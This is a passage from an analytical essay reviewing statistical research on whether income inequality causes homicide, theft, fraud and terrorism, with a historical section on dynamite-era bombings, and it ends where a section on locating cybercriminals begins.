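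Across the four observations, the correlation between inequality and homicide is 0.94. Country B's average Gini is 0.15 higher than country A's, and its average homicide rate is 19.55 per 100,000 higher, or about 6.5 for every 0.05 of Gini. When B's Gini fell by 0.05, its homicide rate rose by 1 per 100,000, although the difference between the countries might suggest a fall of 6.5. In A, inequality rose and homicide fell. If we subtract each country's average from its observations, the correlation is −0.77.

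Both results are correct, but the first is evidence about the predictive claim and the second about the policy claim. They can differ because something lasting about B, such as its gangs or courts, may keep homicide high even if incomes change.

*Inequality and homicide, within-country and between country* (2025), an analysis on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, found more homicide in countries with higher average inequality, but no clear evidence that a country had more homicide in its more unequal years. It used World Bank figures for 143 countries and 1,698 country-years, and its model included each country's average Gini and its Gini in the year in question. On a transformed scale of homicide that behaves much like a logarithm, the coefficient was 0.114 for the average Gini, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 0.008 for the yearly Gini, which was not statistically significant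 (p = 0.16).

The second estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches only about 0.019, while the full difference between countries is about 0.12 per Gini point (the sum of the two coefficients). So the relation within countries is probably less than a sixth as strong as the relation between them. Its direction also varied by country. Inequality rose in Australia and the United States while homicide fell, and Mexico became more equal but had more homicides. In Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, inequality and homicide both fell.

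Economists had argued about this for two decades. *Inequality and violent crime* (Fajnzylber, Lederman and Loayza, 2002) used five-year averages for 39 countries between 1965 and 1995 and found that inequality was linked to homicide within countries as well as between them. Depending on the model, a Gini index one point higher was associated with 1.5% to 8.5% more homicides. International organisations widely repeated the conclusion, but *Good policy can lower violent crime* (Neumayer, 2003) challenged it. Neumayer compared each country with itself over time, using data on up to 117 countries between 1980 and 1997, and concluded that the link with inequality might be spurious. Economic growth, higher incomes and respect for human rights were associated with lower homicide rates.

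A recent study seems to support inequality as a cause of homicide, but its results are fragile. Aransiola, Justus and Ceccato (2024), in *Economic growth, income inequality and lethal violence in developed countries*, studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 2000 to 2018. Missing data left them with 205 of a possible 684 observations. Their model predicts each year's homicide rate from the previous year's rate, inequality, GDP, alcohol consumption and spending on public safety, among other things. In the basic version, the coefficient on the Gini was 4.98, so a rise of 0.05 goes with about 0.25 more homicides per 100,000 people in the same year. This would be a substantial effect, since the OECD average was 2.25 in 2018.

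That coefficient is highly significant in the main results. But the significance calculation assumes that the model's errors are about equally spread across observations, and Aransiola and colleagues' own test indicated that they are not. In an annex, they repeat the analysis with robust standard errors, which do not need this assumption. The standard error rises from 1.5 to 4.2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13. The data are therefore consistent with a large increase in homicide, no effect or a modest reduction. *Violent crime linked to wealth gap in richest countries* (2025), a press release from KTH, the Swedish university where one of the researchers works, nevertheless described the link as strong.

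Another version of the model allows the effect of inequality to depend on GDP. Its estimates do hold up under the stricter calculation, but they are hard to believe. Under the published coefficients, the effect of the Gini is 66.34 − 5.39 × log GDP, which is negative when log GDP exceeds 12.3. Mexico's log GDP is about 13.8, so taken literally, the model implies that greater inequality would reduce homicide in Mexico and in every larger economy. The model also uses total GDP rather than GDP per person, so Iceland and Luxembourg count as low-GDP countries despite being rich.

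Measurement error is the first of two good reasons not to conclude from these studies that inequality has no effect. National Ginis differ greatly between countries but change slowly within them, so random errors make up a larger share of the recorded changes over time than of the recorded differences between countries. If V is the variance of the true changes and N is the variance of the errors, the estimated effect shrinks to V/(V + N) of its true size. With V = 2 and N = 1, the estimate would be a third too small. Some errors are large. The World Bank series mixes surveys of income with surveys of spending, which produce lower Ginis, and researchers often add 6.6 points to the spending Ginis to make the two comparable.

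Still, error is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Errors would have to make up more than 90% of the recorded variation over time to shrink an effect of 0.12 to the 0.008 reported on the blog, and more than 80% to shrink it to 0.019, the top of the confidence interval.

The other reason is that the effect may be delayed. If inequality mainly harms children, who then commit violence as young adults, homicide would rise 15 or 20 years after incomes diverged, and a model that matches each year's homicides with the same year's Gini would miss it. Comparisons between countries capture slow effects, because a country's average reflects decades of its history, but they also capture the effects of everything else in that history. Oberwittler also notes that the recent fall in homicide in Europe and North America seems to have coincided with rising inequality. A delayed effect could be consistent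 with this, but only if something else was strong enough to outweigh it.

### Poverty or inequality

The criminologist William Pridemore argued in 2008 and 2011 that cross-national research on homicide had neglected poverty. Countries set different poverty lines, so he used the infant mortality rate as a common measure of absolute deprivation. When he reanalysed earlier studies with infant mortality included, infant mortality predicted homicide, but inequality was no longer a statistically significant predictor.

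Infant mortality is a disputable measure of poverty. Messner, Raffalovich and Sutton found in 2010 that it predicted homicide better than direct measures of absolute poverty did, and suggested that it might reflect relative poverty instead. Infant mortality also depends on women's education. In a sample of 94 countries, its correlation with a United Nations index of gender inequality was 0.76. A country where many infants die may have more murders because it is poor, because women there have little schooling and few rights, or because its government can't run clinics or police stations.

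Schargrodsky and Freira found nearly the opposite when they measured poverty directly, using the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day, the share below $3.20, and the average shortfall from the poverty line. The coefficient on poverty changed sign from one model to another, while the coefficient on inequality hardly changed once each continent had its own baseline. But almost nobody in rich countries lives on less than $1.90 a day, so that line can't distinguish between those countries, and the result doesn't rule out an effect of poverty as people there experience it.

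Even with better data, researchers should not hold poverty constant if inequality does its harm by leaving more people poor, as in De Courson and Nettle's model, because poverty is then a mediator. Pridemore's result would then mean only that inequality does no harm apart from the poverty it creates, and redistribution could still help by reducing poverty.

Some research on welfare states supports that reading. Rogers and Pridemore compared 30 OECD countries in 2013 and found a weaker link between poverty and homicide where governments provided more social protection. Oberwittler cites several later studies that examined changes within countries and reached similar conclusions. Nearly all the evidence comes from rich countries, and the results depend on how researchers measure social protection. If the findings are right, a government could weaken the link between hardship and violence without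 making market incomes more equal.

### Attempts to isolate cause

Schargrodsky and Freira also used three instrumental variables for inequality: whether a country had been a colony, how many enslaved Africans it had received relative to its population, and how large its native population was before colonisation. These strongly predicted modern inequality. Across 73 countries, each additional Gini point of predicted inequality was associated with 0.85 more homicides per 100,000 people, almost the same as in the ordinary comparison.

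Colonisation and slavery may also increase violence through routes other than inequality, such as corrupt police or hostility between ethnic groups. Schargrodsky and Freira acknowledge this. Their result held when they adjusted for modern ratings of corruption, political stability and the rule of law, and when they allowed the instruments to have a limited direct effect on crime. They call a causal interpretation "plausible". But modern ratings imperfectly measure slavery's effect on institutions, and how large a direct effect to allow is a matter of judgement. The estimate also does not use a separate baseline for each continent, so it may include much of the unexplained violence in Latin America.

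Studies within a single country avoid some of these problems because the places they compare share a constitution and a national government. Buonanno and Vargas compared municipalities in Colombia, using nineteenth-century slavery as the instrument for inequality. They found that inequality was strongly associated with both violent and property crime, even after adjusting for education, economic activity and the quality of law enforcement. The same objection applies here on a smaller scale.

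Enamorado, López-Calva and colleagues (2014), in *Income Inequality and Violent Crime*, used a different instrument for municipalities in Mexico. They took each municipality's past distribution of income and predicted how it would have changed if local incomes had followed national patterns of growth. If high earners gain most nationally, a town that began with a few high earners and many low earners will grow more unequal, for reasons that have little to do with crime there. Inequality predicted this way raised drug-related killings during the drug war that began in 2006, but had no clear effect in the years before it.

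That difference in timing matters for technology. Mexican towns had been unequal long before 2006, but the spread of gangs then increased the opportunity for violence by giving recruits weapons, contacts and pay. If inequality mainly adds to the number of people who would take such an opportunity, its effect could stay hidden until the opportunity comes. This is a reason for caution about the weak results within countries, most of which average over periods with different opportunities. However, the drug war was an extreme case, and inequality may affect organised killing for profit differently from the quarrels behind many ordinary homicides.

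### Theft and the trouble with police records

Theft should test the economic theories better than homicide does, since thieves want money. But police learn of most thefts only if the victim reports them, and people report more when they trust the police, have insurance or can easily reach a police station. Suppose an equal country has 1,000 robberies per 100,000 people and an unequal one has 2,000. If victims report 60% of robberies in the equal country, because they trust the police more, and 25% in the unequal one, police will record 600 robberies per 100,000 people in the equal country and 500 in the unequal one. The equal country will then appear to have more robbery, although its true rate is half as high.

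*Measurement Error and the Effect of Inequality on Experienced versus Reported Crime* (Gibson and Kim, 2006) compared the crime people experienced with the crime reported to police, using surveys of more than 140,000 people in 37 countries between 1992 and 2000. Interviewers asked people whether they had been victims of particular crimes in the past year and whether anyone had told the police. About 8.4% of people in industrial countries and 7.3% in developing countries had been assaulted or threatened with assault. Counting only incidents reported to the police, the figures were 3.2% and 1.6%, which made these crimes look twice as common in industrial countries. Robbery was nearly four times as common in developing countries as in industrial ones, but less than twice as common when counting only reported incidents.

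Gibson and Kim then estimated the effect of inequality twice, once with the crimes people had experienced and once with only the reported ones. The table gives their within-country estimates of how much the share of people victimised changes when the Gini rises by 10 points.

| Crime | Share reported, industrial countries | Share reported, developing countries | Effect on experienced crime | Effect on reported crime |
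|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car theft | 96% | 92% | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Burglary | 82% | 55% | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Robbery | 55% | 26% | 2.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Assault and threats | 37% | 21% | 1.1 points (not significant) | 0.1 points (not significant) |

Police reports would miss three-quarters of the effect for robbery. Comparing a country with itself over time does not solve this, because reporting rates also change. In Britain, victims reported 39% of crimes in 1983, when unemployment was 12.4%, and 49% in 1991, when it was 8.8%. If hard times increase crime but make victims less likely to report it, police figures will understate the increase.

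The best-known study that found no link between inequality and theft is Neumayer (2005), *Inequality and violent crime*, which analysed Interpol's police figures on robbery and violent theft for 1980 to 1997. Neumayer first limited the sample to 33 countries that Fajnzylber, Lederman and Loayza had also used. Within these countries over time, a one-point rise in the Gini coefficient was associated with about 3% more robberies, which supported their earlier result. With 59 countries, the estimate fell to 1.3% and was no longer statistically significant. Neumayer concluded that the earlier finding depended on a small and unrepresentative group of countries.

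However, the estimate of 1.3% per point has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5% to 3%, so a 10-point rise in the Gini might reduce robbery slightly or increase it by more than a third. If police figures understate the effect as much as Gibson and Kim found, the true effect could be larger still. Neumayer acknowledged that inequality may have changed too little within countries for him to detect an effect, but he also pointed out that other factors that change slowly, such as the share of women in paid work, were clearly related to robbery in the same data.

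Gibson and Kim had only 82 national surveys, two or three from each country, and in most poorer countries the interviews took place only in the largest cities. Sixteen of the 37 countries were former communist states that went through sudden economic and political upheaval in the 1990s. The collapse of the old state could have raised both inequality and theft there. The estimates adjust for each country's lasting features but not for such an upheaval.

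Schargrodsky and Freira used a longer series from Latin America, with answers from 281,418 people in 18 countries between 1995 and 2018, and compared each country with itself over time. After adjustment for factors including poverty, schooling and economic growth, when the Gini was 10 points higher, the share of people who said that someone in their household had been a victim of crime was 5.8 percentage points higher, against an average of 37%. The result is less certain than the large number of interviews might imply, because inequality is measured for each country rather than each person. When Schargrodsky and Freira allowed for this, the estimate was significant only at the weaker 10% level.

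The Latin American surveys also suggest that theft and homicide have partly different causes. El Salvador, Honduras, Colombia and Brazil have some of the highest murder rates in the region, but people there reported about as much crime overall as people in Chile, Argentina and Uruguay, where murder is much rarer. Richer Latin Americans are robbed more often than poorer ones, as Becker's model would predict if thieves choose victims with more to steal, but the poor are murdered more often.

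### Fraud

Ordinary fraud resembles AI-assisted crime more than robbery does, because it depends on deception and can be committed from a distance. But none of these cross-national studies measures fraud separately. They use counts of homicides, robberies, burglaries, car crime and assaults, or survey questions about crime in general. Their results are a poor guide to fraud, because a robber needs little training and takes a physical risk, whereas a fraudster may need good language skills, a bank account and a believable story. Someone with a steady job and access to an employer's accounts can be well placed to commit fraud without being desperate.

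Police records also miss more fraud than robbery, because fraud victims may never find out about the crime or may tell only their bank. Victim surveys would reveal the unreported cases, but like most police records they would identify the victim's country and not the offender's. A study of fraud and inequality would have to start from investigations that trace the offender, which police complete in only some cases and more easily in some countries than others.

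### Pooled estimates and publication bias

With so many conflicting studies, it is tempting to take an average. The danger is that journals may prefer positive results, so that the published studies exaggerate the effect. Small, imprecise studies are the most vulnerable, because they reach statistical significance only when their estimates happen to be large. Statisticians therefore check whether imprecise studies report bigger effects, and fit a line:

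estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

If b₁ is clearly above zero, publication bias is likely. b₀ is the effect we would expect a perfectly precise study to find. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.10 report an average effect of 0.20, and those with a standard error of 0.05 report 0.12. The simple average is 0.16, but b₀, the line's value at a standard error of zero, is 0.04.

Pazzona (2024), in *Revisiting the Income Inequality-Crime Puzzle*, applied this test and newer ones to 1,341 estimates from 43 studies in economics journals. After correction for publication bias, the estimated effect of inequality on crime was between 0.007 and 0.123, depending on the method. Pazzona calls this statistically significant but economically insignificant, and concludes that any effect is minimal at best. If these figures are partial correlations, as is common in economics meta-analyses, even 0.123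 would mean that inequality accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in crime that other factors leave unexplained. Pazzona found limited evidence of publication bias, so the correction isn't the main reason the effect is small.

Nivette's high ranking for inequality and Pazzona's tiny effect can both be right. Nivette reviewed comparisons of whole countries, most of which did not control for lasting differences between those countries. Pazzona drew on economics studies, which more often try to control for such differences, and found that leaving out relevant variables biased the estimates. The result may also depend on the region. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Income Inequality and Crime in Europe* (Kim, Seo and Hong, 2022) found a positive relation between inequality and crime in Eastern and Northern Europe but not in the rest of the continent.

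Pazzona also reports that inequality was related to other crimes as well as property crime, although a simple weighing of gains and losses would predict an effect only on property crime. Measures of inequality that respond to incomes in the middle and at the top produced larger effects. That fits resentment of the rich, or the greater rewards of stealing from them, better than it fits the desperation threshold, which locates the problem among the poorest. The pooled estimates can't separate resentment from greater rewards.

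## Inequality and terrorism

Terrorism is a better test than theft of Bengio's idea that inequality leads to harm by making people feel wronged, because terrorists usually want to change or punish a society, while thieves want money. *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism* (Enders, Hoover and Sandler, 2014) defines terrorism as planned violence, or the threat of it, by individuals or groups other than governments to achieve a political goal by frightening people beyond the immediate victims.

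In a domestic attack, the attackers and victims all come from the country where it takes place, while a transnational attack involves at least two countries. This makes it easier to use domestic attacks to test whether unequal societies produce their own attackers. Testing this with transnational attacks requires knowing where the attackers came from, which the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) doesn't record, although it covers both kinds of attack.

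The number of attacks is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that the GTD's annual count rose from 619 attacks and 166 deaths in 1970 to 9,060 attacks and 22,255 deaths in 2018. Deaths per attack rose from about 0.3 to 2.5, perhaps partly because the attackers changed. According to Enders and colleagues, the left-wing groups of the 1970s and 1980s generally tried to limit harm to bystanders, while the religious fundamentalists who became more prominent in the early 1990s wanted to kill as many people as possible.

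### A study of 113 countries

*Income inequality, redistribution and domestic terrorism* (Krieger and Meierrieks, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence that inequality increases terrorism. It covers 113 countries between 1984 and 2012, using records from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) that other researchers had sorted into domestic and transnational attacks. The GTD relies on news articles and other public sources, so it probably misses more attacks where the press is weak or censored.

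The average country had 12.8 domestic attacks a year, which killed or injured 60 people, but some countries had none and one had 1,252 in a single year. Krieger and Meierrieks used negative binomial regression, which suits such uneven counts. It models the logarithm of the expected number of attacks, so a change in inequality multiplies that number instead of adding to it. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers, and adjusted for democracy, civil war, population, income per person, government consumption and the share of people in ethnic groups excluded from political power.

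Each extra point on the 100-point Gini scale was associated with 7.4% more domestic attacks (the coefficient was 0.071, and e^0.071 ≈ 1.074), with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%. A 10-point difference corresponds to roughly twice as many attacks. For an otherwise average country, the model predicted 4.1 attacks a year with a Gini of 30 and 9.5 with a Gini of 50. The number of people killed or injured rose at a similar rate, 6.8% per point.

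The result held when Krieger and Meierrieks used a measure of pay inequality between industries, and when they left out Western Europe and South America. Income per person had no clear relation to terrorism. Doubling the population was associated with about 69% more attacks, so more populous countries had more attacks in total but fewer per person.

The main weakness is that the model adjusts for world region and year but not for each country's lasting characteristics, so it relies heavily on comparisons between countries in the same region, such as Colombia and Uruguay in South America. Colombia had decades of guerrilla war, which the model includes only as a yes-or-no variable for years with more than 1,000 battle deaths. Comparisons between countries greatly overstated how much homicide changed when a single country became more or less equal, and the same could be true for terrorism.

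### Are the instruments credible?

Krieger and Meierrieks also tried three instrumental variables for inequality. For each one, the table gives the increase in domestic attacks per Gini point, with and without the instrument, in the same sample.

| Instrument | Reason it should predict inequality | Without instrument | With instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality ten years earlier | Inequality changes slowly | 5.2% | 6.9% |
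| People aged 40–59 as a share of those aged 15–69 | Competition among workers in their best-paid years lowers their pay | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Agriculture's share of the economy | Industrialisation at first enriches a small group | 7.5% | 7.1% |

All three estimates are positive and statistically significant, but each instrument has a serious problem. Using inequality from ten years earlier makes it less likely that terrorism caused the inequality, but doesn't account for confounders that change slowly, such as weak courts.

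The age instrument is invalid if young populations are more violent for reasons unrelated to inequality. One earlier study found more terrorism in countries with many young people, but a larger review did not. The instrument was also too weak to use with the adjustments for region and year, so Krieger and Meierrieks dropped those adjustments. The resulting estimate of 12.7% may partly reflect differences between rich, ageing regions and poor, young ones.

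Krieger and Meierrieks defend the agriculture instrument by pointing out that agriculture's share of the economy is almost uncorrelated with terrorism (−0.02). This is weak support, because if farming economies are more equal and equality reduces terrorism, farming economies should have less terrorism. A correlation near zero might mean that inequality has little effect on terrorism, or that some other effect of agriculture cancels out the reduction, which would make the instrument invalid.

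### Institutions and redistribution

Some of the association disappears after controlling for the quality of institutions. Controlling for human rights reduces the increase in terrorism per Gini point from 7.4% to 3.1%. Controlling for the rule of law reduces it to 5.8%, and controlling for corruption reduces it to 6.3%. Krieger and Meierrieks interpret this to mean that the rich use their money to bend laws and courts in their favour, and that the resulting abuses provoke violence. They found no similar role for education or investment. However, the results would look the same if bad institutions caused both inequality and terrorism. The human rights result is especially hard to interpret because the measure covers abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, which governments also commit in response to terrorism.

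Krieger and Meierrieks then studied redistribution directly, measuring it as each country's Gini before taxes and transfers divided by its Gini afterwards. A ratio of 1 means no redistribution, and a ratio of 1.5 means taxes and transfers cut the Gini by a third, for example from 45 to 30. Their model predicted 9.1 domestic attacks a year at a ratio of 1 and 3.7 at a ratio of 1.5.

The central estimate was a fall of about half in deaths and injuries between the same two ratios, but this reduction was not statistically significant. Deaths and injuries vary so much from year to year that even a large effect would be hard to detect, so the result isn't good evidence that redistribution fails to prevent them.

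Krieger and Meierrieks illustrate the result by comparing Canada and Argentina, which had nearly the same inequality before redistribution. Redistribution lowered the Gini from 45.5 to about 30 in Canada, which had 24 domestic attacks over the whole period, but only from 45 to 42.5 in Argentina, which had almost 300. However, Argentina had emerged from military rule in 1983, a year before the data begin, and went through several economic crises that Canada avoided, so redistribution is only one of many possible reasons for the difference.

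### How terrorism could increase inequality

Attacks can lead a government to spend more on security and less on welfare. They can shrink the economy and therefore tax revenue, which leaves less money to redistribute. They also change who earns what. In Israel, terrorism helped defence companies and hurt other businesses. Attacks that frighten away tourists tend to hurt workers who were already badly paid.

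*The effect of terrorism on economic inequality in democracies and non-democracies* (Meierrieks, 2025) examined this reverse effect in 163 countries between 1980 and 2018. More terrorism led to more income inequality in democracies but not in other countries. Inequality rose because governments redistributed less through taxes and transfers, not because terrorism damaged the economy. Meierrieks argues that democratic governments are more likely to reduce redistribution in response to terrorism because they depend on broad support from voters.

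This finding weakens the case that redistribution prevents terrorism. If attacks cause democracies to redistribute less, peaceful democracies will have more generous welfare states even if welfare has no effect on terrorism. In the 2019 study, Krieger and Meierrieks related each year's attacks to the previous year's redistribution, but a terrorist campaign can last several years, so earlier attacks could have affected both that redistribution and the later attacks.

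### Studies that find a weak link or none

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Does Income Inequality Lead to Terrorism?* (Krieger and Meierrieks 2015), produced a very different result. It averaged data for 79 countries over 2002–2012 and combined domestic and transnational attacks. In ordinary regressions, inequality had no clear relation to terrorism. The paper then used an instrument for inequality based on how much of a country's farmland suits wheat rather than sugar cane, since sugar plantations historically concentrated wealth. With this instrument, each additional Gini point was associated with an 18% increase in a score that combines attacks, casualties and property damage.

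Krieger and Meierrieks suggest that reverse causation and measurement error hid the effect in the ordinary regressions. But if terrorism raises inequality, as they argue, the ordinary regressions would overestimate the effect of inequality on terrorism, because the estimate would include some of the effect running the other way. Correcting for reverse causation should therefore lower the coefficient, but it rose from 0.011 to 0.166.

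Measurement error could shrink the estimate this much only if errors made up about 93% of the recorded differences in inequality between countries, which is hard to believe for a sample that ranges from Denmark to South Africa. Both estimates are imprecise, so chance may account for part of the gap between them.

The instrument may be flawed. In the same paper, the inequality predicted from farmland was associated with ethnic and religious tensions, insecure property rights and low school enrolment. Krieger and Meierrieks interpret these as steps by which inequality leads to terrorism, but a history of plantation farming could have caused each of them directly rather than through inequality.

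The choice of years and countries seems to contribute to the difference between the 2015 and 2019 results, which may also arise because inequality affects only domestic attacks. James Piazza, a political scientist, found no link between inequality and transnational terrorism in 2006 but did find one with domestic terrorism in 2011. However, *Does Income Inequality Lead to Terrorism?* (Krieger and Meierrieks, 2016), a later version of the 2015 paper with 114 countries and data from 1985 on, found a link even when counting all attacks.

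In *Is there a relationship between inequality and terrorism?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ijaz (2021) compared each of 139 countries with itself over time, from 2001 to 2018. They measured inequality mainly by the income shares of the top 1% and top 10%. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data instead of assuming a straight line. The relationship between inequality and terrorism was barely positive for both attacks and deaths, and slightly stronger in developing countries.

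This result is weaker evidence against an effect than it might seem from the number of countries. Missing data on the control variables left only 647 yearly observations for all attacks and 288 for deaths in domestic attacks. Inequality also changes slowly, which makes an effect within countries harder to detect. Controlling for corruption may have hidden part of an effect too, since inequality may increase terrorism partly by increasing corruption. Still, as with homicide, inequality is clearly associated with terrorism between countries, but there is little sign of an association within them.

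The association may also have weakened over time. Krieger and Meierrieks report that Enders, Hoover and Sandler found a link between inequality and terrorism before 1993 but not afterwards. In Krieger and Meierrieks' own data, each additional Gini point was associated with 10.7% more domestic attacks up to 1992 and 5.9% more from 1993 on, although the difference could be due to chance. A weaker association would make sense if inequality matters most to left-wing groups, whose stated aim was often to redistribute wealth.

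### The background of attackers

In 2003, the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková tested whether poverty drives people to terrorism, using the biographies of 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. About 28% of them came from poor families, compared with 33% of the Lebanese population, and the fighters were more likely than other Lebanese to have attended secondary school. Palestinian suicide bombers were not especially poor either.

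These results count against the desperation threshold as an explanation of terrorism, but they don't rule out an effect of inequality. A well-off person may be angry about how others live, which Krueger and Malečková called a "Robin Hood model" of terrorism. Armed groups also choose among volunteers. Suppose 100 people volunteer because of hardship, 20 of them have degrees, and the group needs ten attackers. If it prefers educated people, all ten will have degrees, even though hardship led them to volunteer. Some research that Enders and colleagues review found that high unemployment allowed terrorist leaders to recruit people with more skills.

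Comparisons of countries have not shown that poverty matters much either. The economist Alberto Abadie found in 2006 that poor countries did not have a higher risk of terrorism after he adjusted for political freedom and other national characteristics. The risk was highest in countries with intermediate political freedom. People in such countries may be free enough to organise but unable to change the government peacefully, though Abadie's data could not confirm this. He included inequality in only one of eleven models, although his work is often cited against economic explanations in general.

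Martin Gassebner and Simon Luechinger carried out the broadest test in 2011. They ran millions of regressions with different combinations of control variables to see which of 65 proposed causes were consistently related to terrorism. They concluded that economic development mattered little, if at all. However, only eight of the 43 earlier studies they reviewed had considered inequality. Their method also tends to understate the effect of any cause that works through other variables, because many of the regressions control for those variables.

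### Terrorism and middle incomes

Enders and colleagues found that terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2010 were concentrated in middle-income countries, a pattern that studies testing for a linear relation between income and terrorism may miss. They argue that people in very poor countries lack the money to sustain a terrorist campaign, while rich countries can afford effective policing and give potential recruits more to lose. After the early 1990s, the concentration moved towards poorer countries as religious and separatist groups replaced left-wing ones. For transnational attacks, the source countries were more likely to be low-income than the target countries were.

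Jetter, Mahmood and Stadelmann (2021), in *Income and Terrorism*, looked for the same curve within countries. They matched attacks to income in 1,527 states, provinces and counties in 75 countries between 1970 and 2014, and compared each region with itself over time. With y as income per person, their model was essentially:

log(expected attacks) = b₀ + b₁ ln y + b₂ (ln y)²

If b₂ is negative, attacks rise with income up to the point where ln y = −b₁/(2b₂), and then fall. Attacks peaked at an income of about $12,800 per person, adjusted for prices and inflation, and 63% of the observations were below that level. The pattern held for domestic and transnational attacks, and for left-wing, right-wing, separatist and religious groups. Religious terrorism peaked at a lower income than left-wing or right-wing terrorism.

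The exact peak depends on the formula, which forces the curve to be symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The formula therefore predicts the same number of attacks for a region with an income of $3,200, a quarter of the peak, as for one with $51,200, four times the peak. Enders and colleagues found that a formula of this kind did not adequately fit any of their eight datasets. In their 2019 study, Krieger and Meierrieks found no middle-income peak in domestic terrorism, and allowing for one did not change their estimate for inequality.

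If the curve is right, helping a poor region grow could increase terrorism there for a time, whereas Becker's model predicts that better lawful pay reduces crime. The study doesn't show what a more equal distribution would do, because Jetter and colleagues had no direct measure of changes in inequality within each region.

### Inequality between groups

Terrorism is also unevenly spread within countries. Jetter and colleagues counted 1,544 attacks in Northern Ireland between 1970 and 2014, and four in the North of England. The United Kingdom's national Gini coefficient can't explain that difference because it covers both regions. The conflict was over which state Northern Ireland should belong to, and Catholics there had long complained of discrimination in jobs, housing and voting.

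Researchers call differences between ethnic, religious or regional groups horizontal inequality, and differences between individuals or households vertical inequality. The Gini measures only vertical inequality. Jeffrey Dixon reviewed 46 statistical studies of civil war in 2009 and found little evidence that vertical inequality causes it. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch then compared the wealth of ethnic groups in 2011, by combining maps of where groups live with maps of economic output. One of their measures was:

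horizontal inequality = [ln(g/G)]²

Here g is the group's average income and G is the national average. The measure is zero for a group whose average income equals the national average, and it rises as the group becomes richer or poorer than the rest of the country. The five people in the earlier example, with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, have an average income of 40 and a Gini of 0.40 however they are grouped. If the three poorest form one group, their average is 20 and their score is [ln(20/40)]², or 0.48. If the people with 10, 20 and 100 form a group instead, their average is about 43 and their score is less than 0.01.

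Cederman and colleagues found that groups much poorer or much richer than the national average were more likely to fight the government. The Basque Country, for example, was one of the wealthiest parts of Spain during the decades when the separatist group ETA carried out attacks there. Taxing a rich region to help poor ones would lower the national Gini, but it could add to the rich region's grievances.

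Piazza (2011) found that countries where minorities faced economic discrimination had more domestic terrorist attacks. Krieger and Meierrieks (2019) found that the share of people in ethnic groups excluded from power predicted domestic attacks in every main model. An increase in that share from 10% to 20% was associated with about a third more attacks, roughly the same increase as for a 4-point rise in the Gini.

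Group differences might matter more than the Gini because poor people scattered across a country may have little in common and nobody specific to blame. Members of a poor minority, by contrast, can see that they are poor together, and they often share a language, leaders and neighbourhoods where an armed group can raise money and hide. A terrorist campaign needs few attackers, but it usually needs this kind of support.

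Governments may exclude a group from power because some of its members are already violent, so the exclusion may be a result of the violence rather than its cause. In the African surveys by Sakstrup and Bartusevičius, people's sense that their group was treated unjustly predicted political violence, but economic inequality between groups did not. An income gap may therefore lead to violence only when people believe that someone has wronged them.

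### The dynamite era

Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, is an early example of a powerful technology that private individuals could suddenly use. It was far stronger than gunpowder and much safer to handle than liquid nitroglycerine. Mines, quarries and railway builders used so much of it that it was easy to buy or steal.

Groups with very different motives adopted dynamite. Russian revolutionaries bombed the tsar's Winter Palace in 1880. Irish-American nationalists attacked railway stations, the Tower of London and the House of Commons between 1881 and 1885. In Paris, the anarchist Ravachol bombed the homes of a judge and a prosecutor in 1892 with dynamite stolen from a quarry.

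Bombers in 1890s France came from different backgrounds. Auguste Vaillant, who threw a home-made bomb into the French Chamber of Deputies in 1893, was poor and struggled to feed his family. Émile Henry, who bombed a Paris café two months later, came from an educated family and had been a gifted student. Vaillant's bomb killed nobody and Henry's killed one person, so easy access to explosives did not by itself lead to mass killing.

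*Class warfare* (Klotzbücher, Krieger and Meierrieks, 2021) studies social-revolutionary terrorism between 1860 and 1950, meaning violence by anarchists, communists and others who wanted to overthrow the social order. It traces this violence to the political exclusion of the poor, which differs from income inequality. Two countries can have the same income gaps while workers can vote and form parties in only one of them. If exclusion is the cause, extending political rights could reduce violence even if income inequality stays the same.

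This explanation fits Russia well, since it had no elected national parliament until 1906, but it fits France badly. Nearly all French men could vote by the 1890s, yet some of the best-known anarchist bombings happened there. Voting rights may not have given workers much real influence, but testing this requires a measure of influence that doesn't depend on whether violence followed.

Wealth inequality is no better at explaining where the bombs went off. Wealth was at least as concentrated in Britain as in France, but most of the bombs in Britain were part of the campaign for Irish independence, and British anarchists carried out very few attacks. Inequality can't easily explain the timing either, because wealth in Western Europe was highly concentrated from long before 1867 until the First World War, while the bombings came in short waves.

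Governments mostly responded by policing the technology and the people who used it. In April 1883, after a series of Irish bombings, the British Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single day. The act made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances, even if the police could not prove a plan to use them. The Irish campaign ended in 1885, but it is hard to say how much the law contributed, because the police had arrested many of the bombers and Irish politicians were gaining influence in Parliament.

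## Inequality and the places cybercriminals work from

To find out whether unequal countries produce more cybercriminals, researchers first have to establish which countries cybercriminals work from. A French anarchist in the 1890s had to carry his bomb to the target himself, so police who caught him could find out where he came from. But cybercriminals can rob or blackmail people on another continent without leaving home, and most hide their location.

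*Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) quotes an example from the criminologist Alex Kigerl. An offender in Romania controls infected computers, most of them in the United States, and uses them to send spam all over the world. The spam links to fraudulent websites hosted in China. Tracing the emails would lead investigators to the United States, and tracing the websites would lead them to China, rather than to the offender in Romania.

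Some researchers count the internet addresses that attacks come from, which shows where the machines are. Others ask professional investigators where the offenders are.

### Where the machines are

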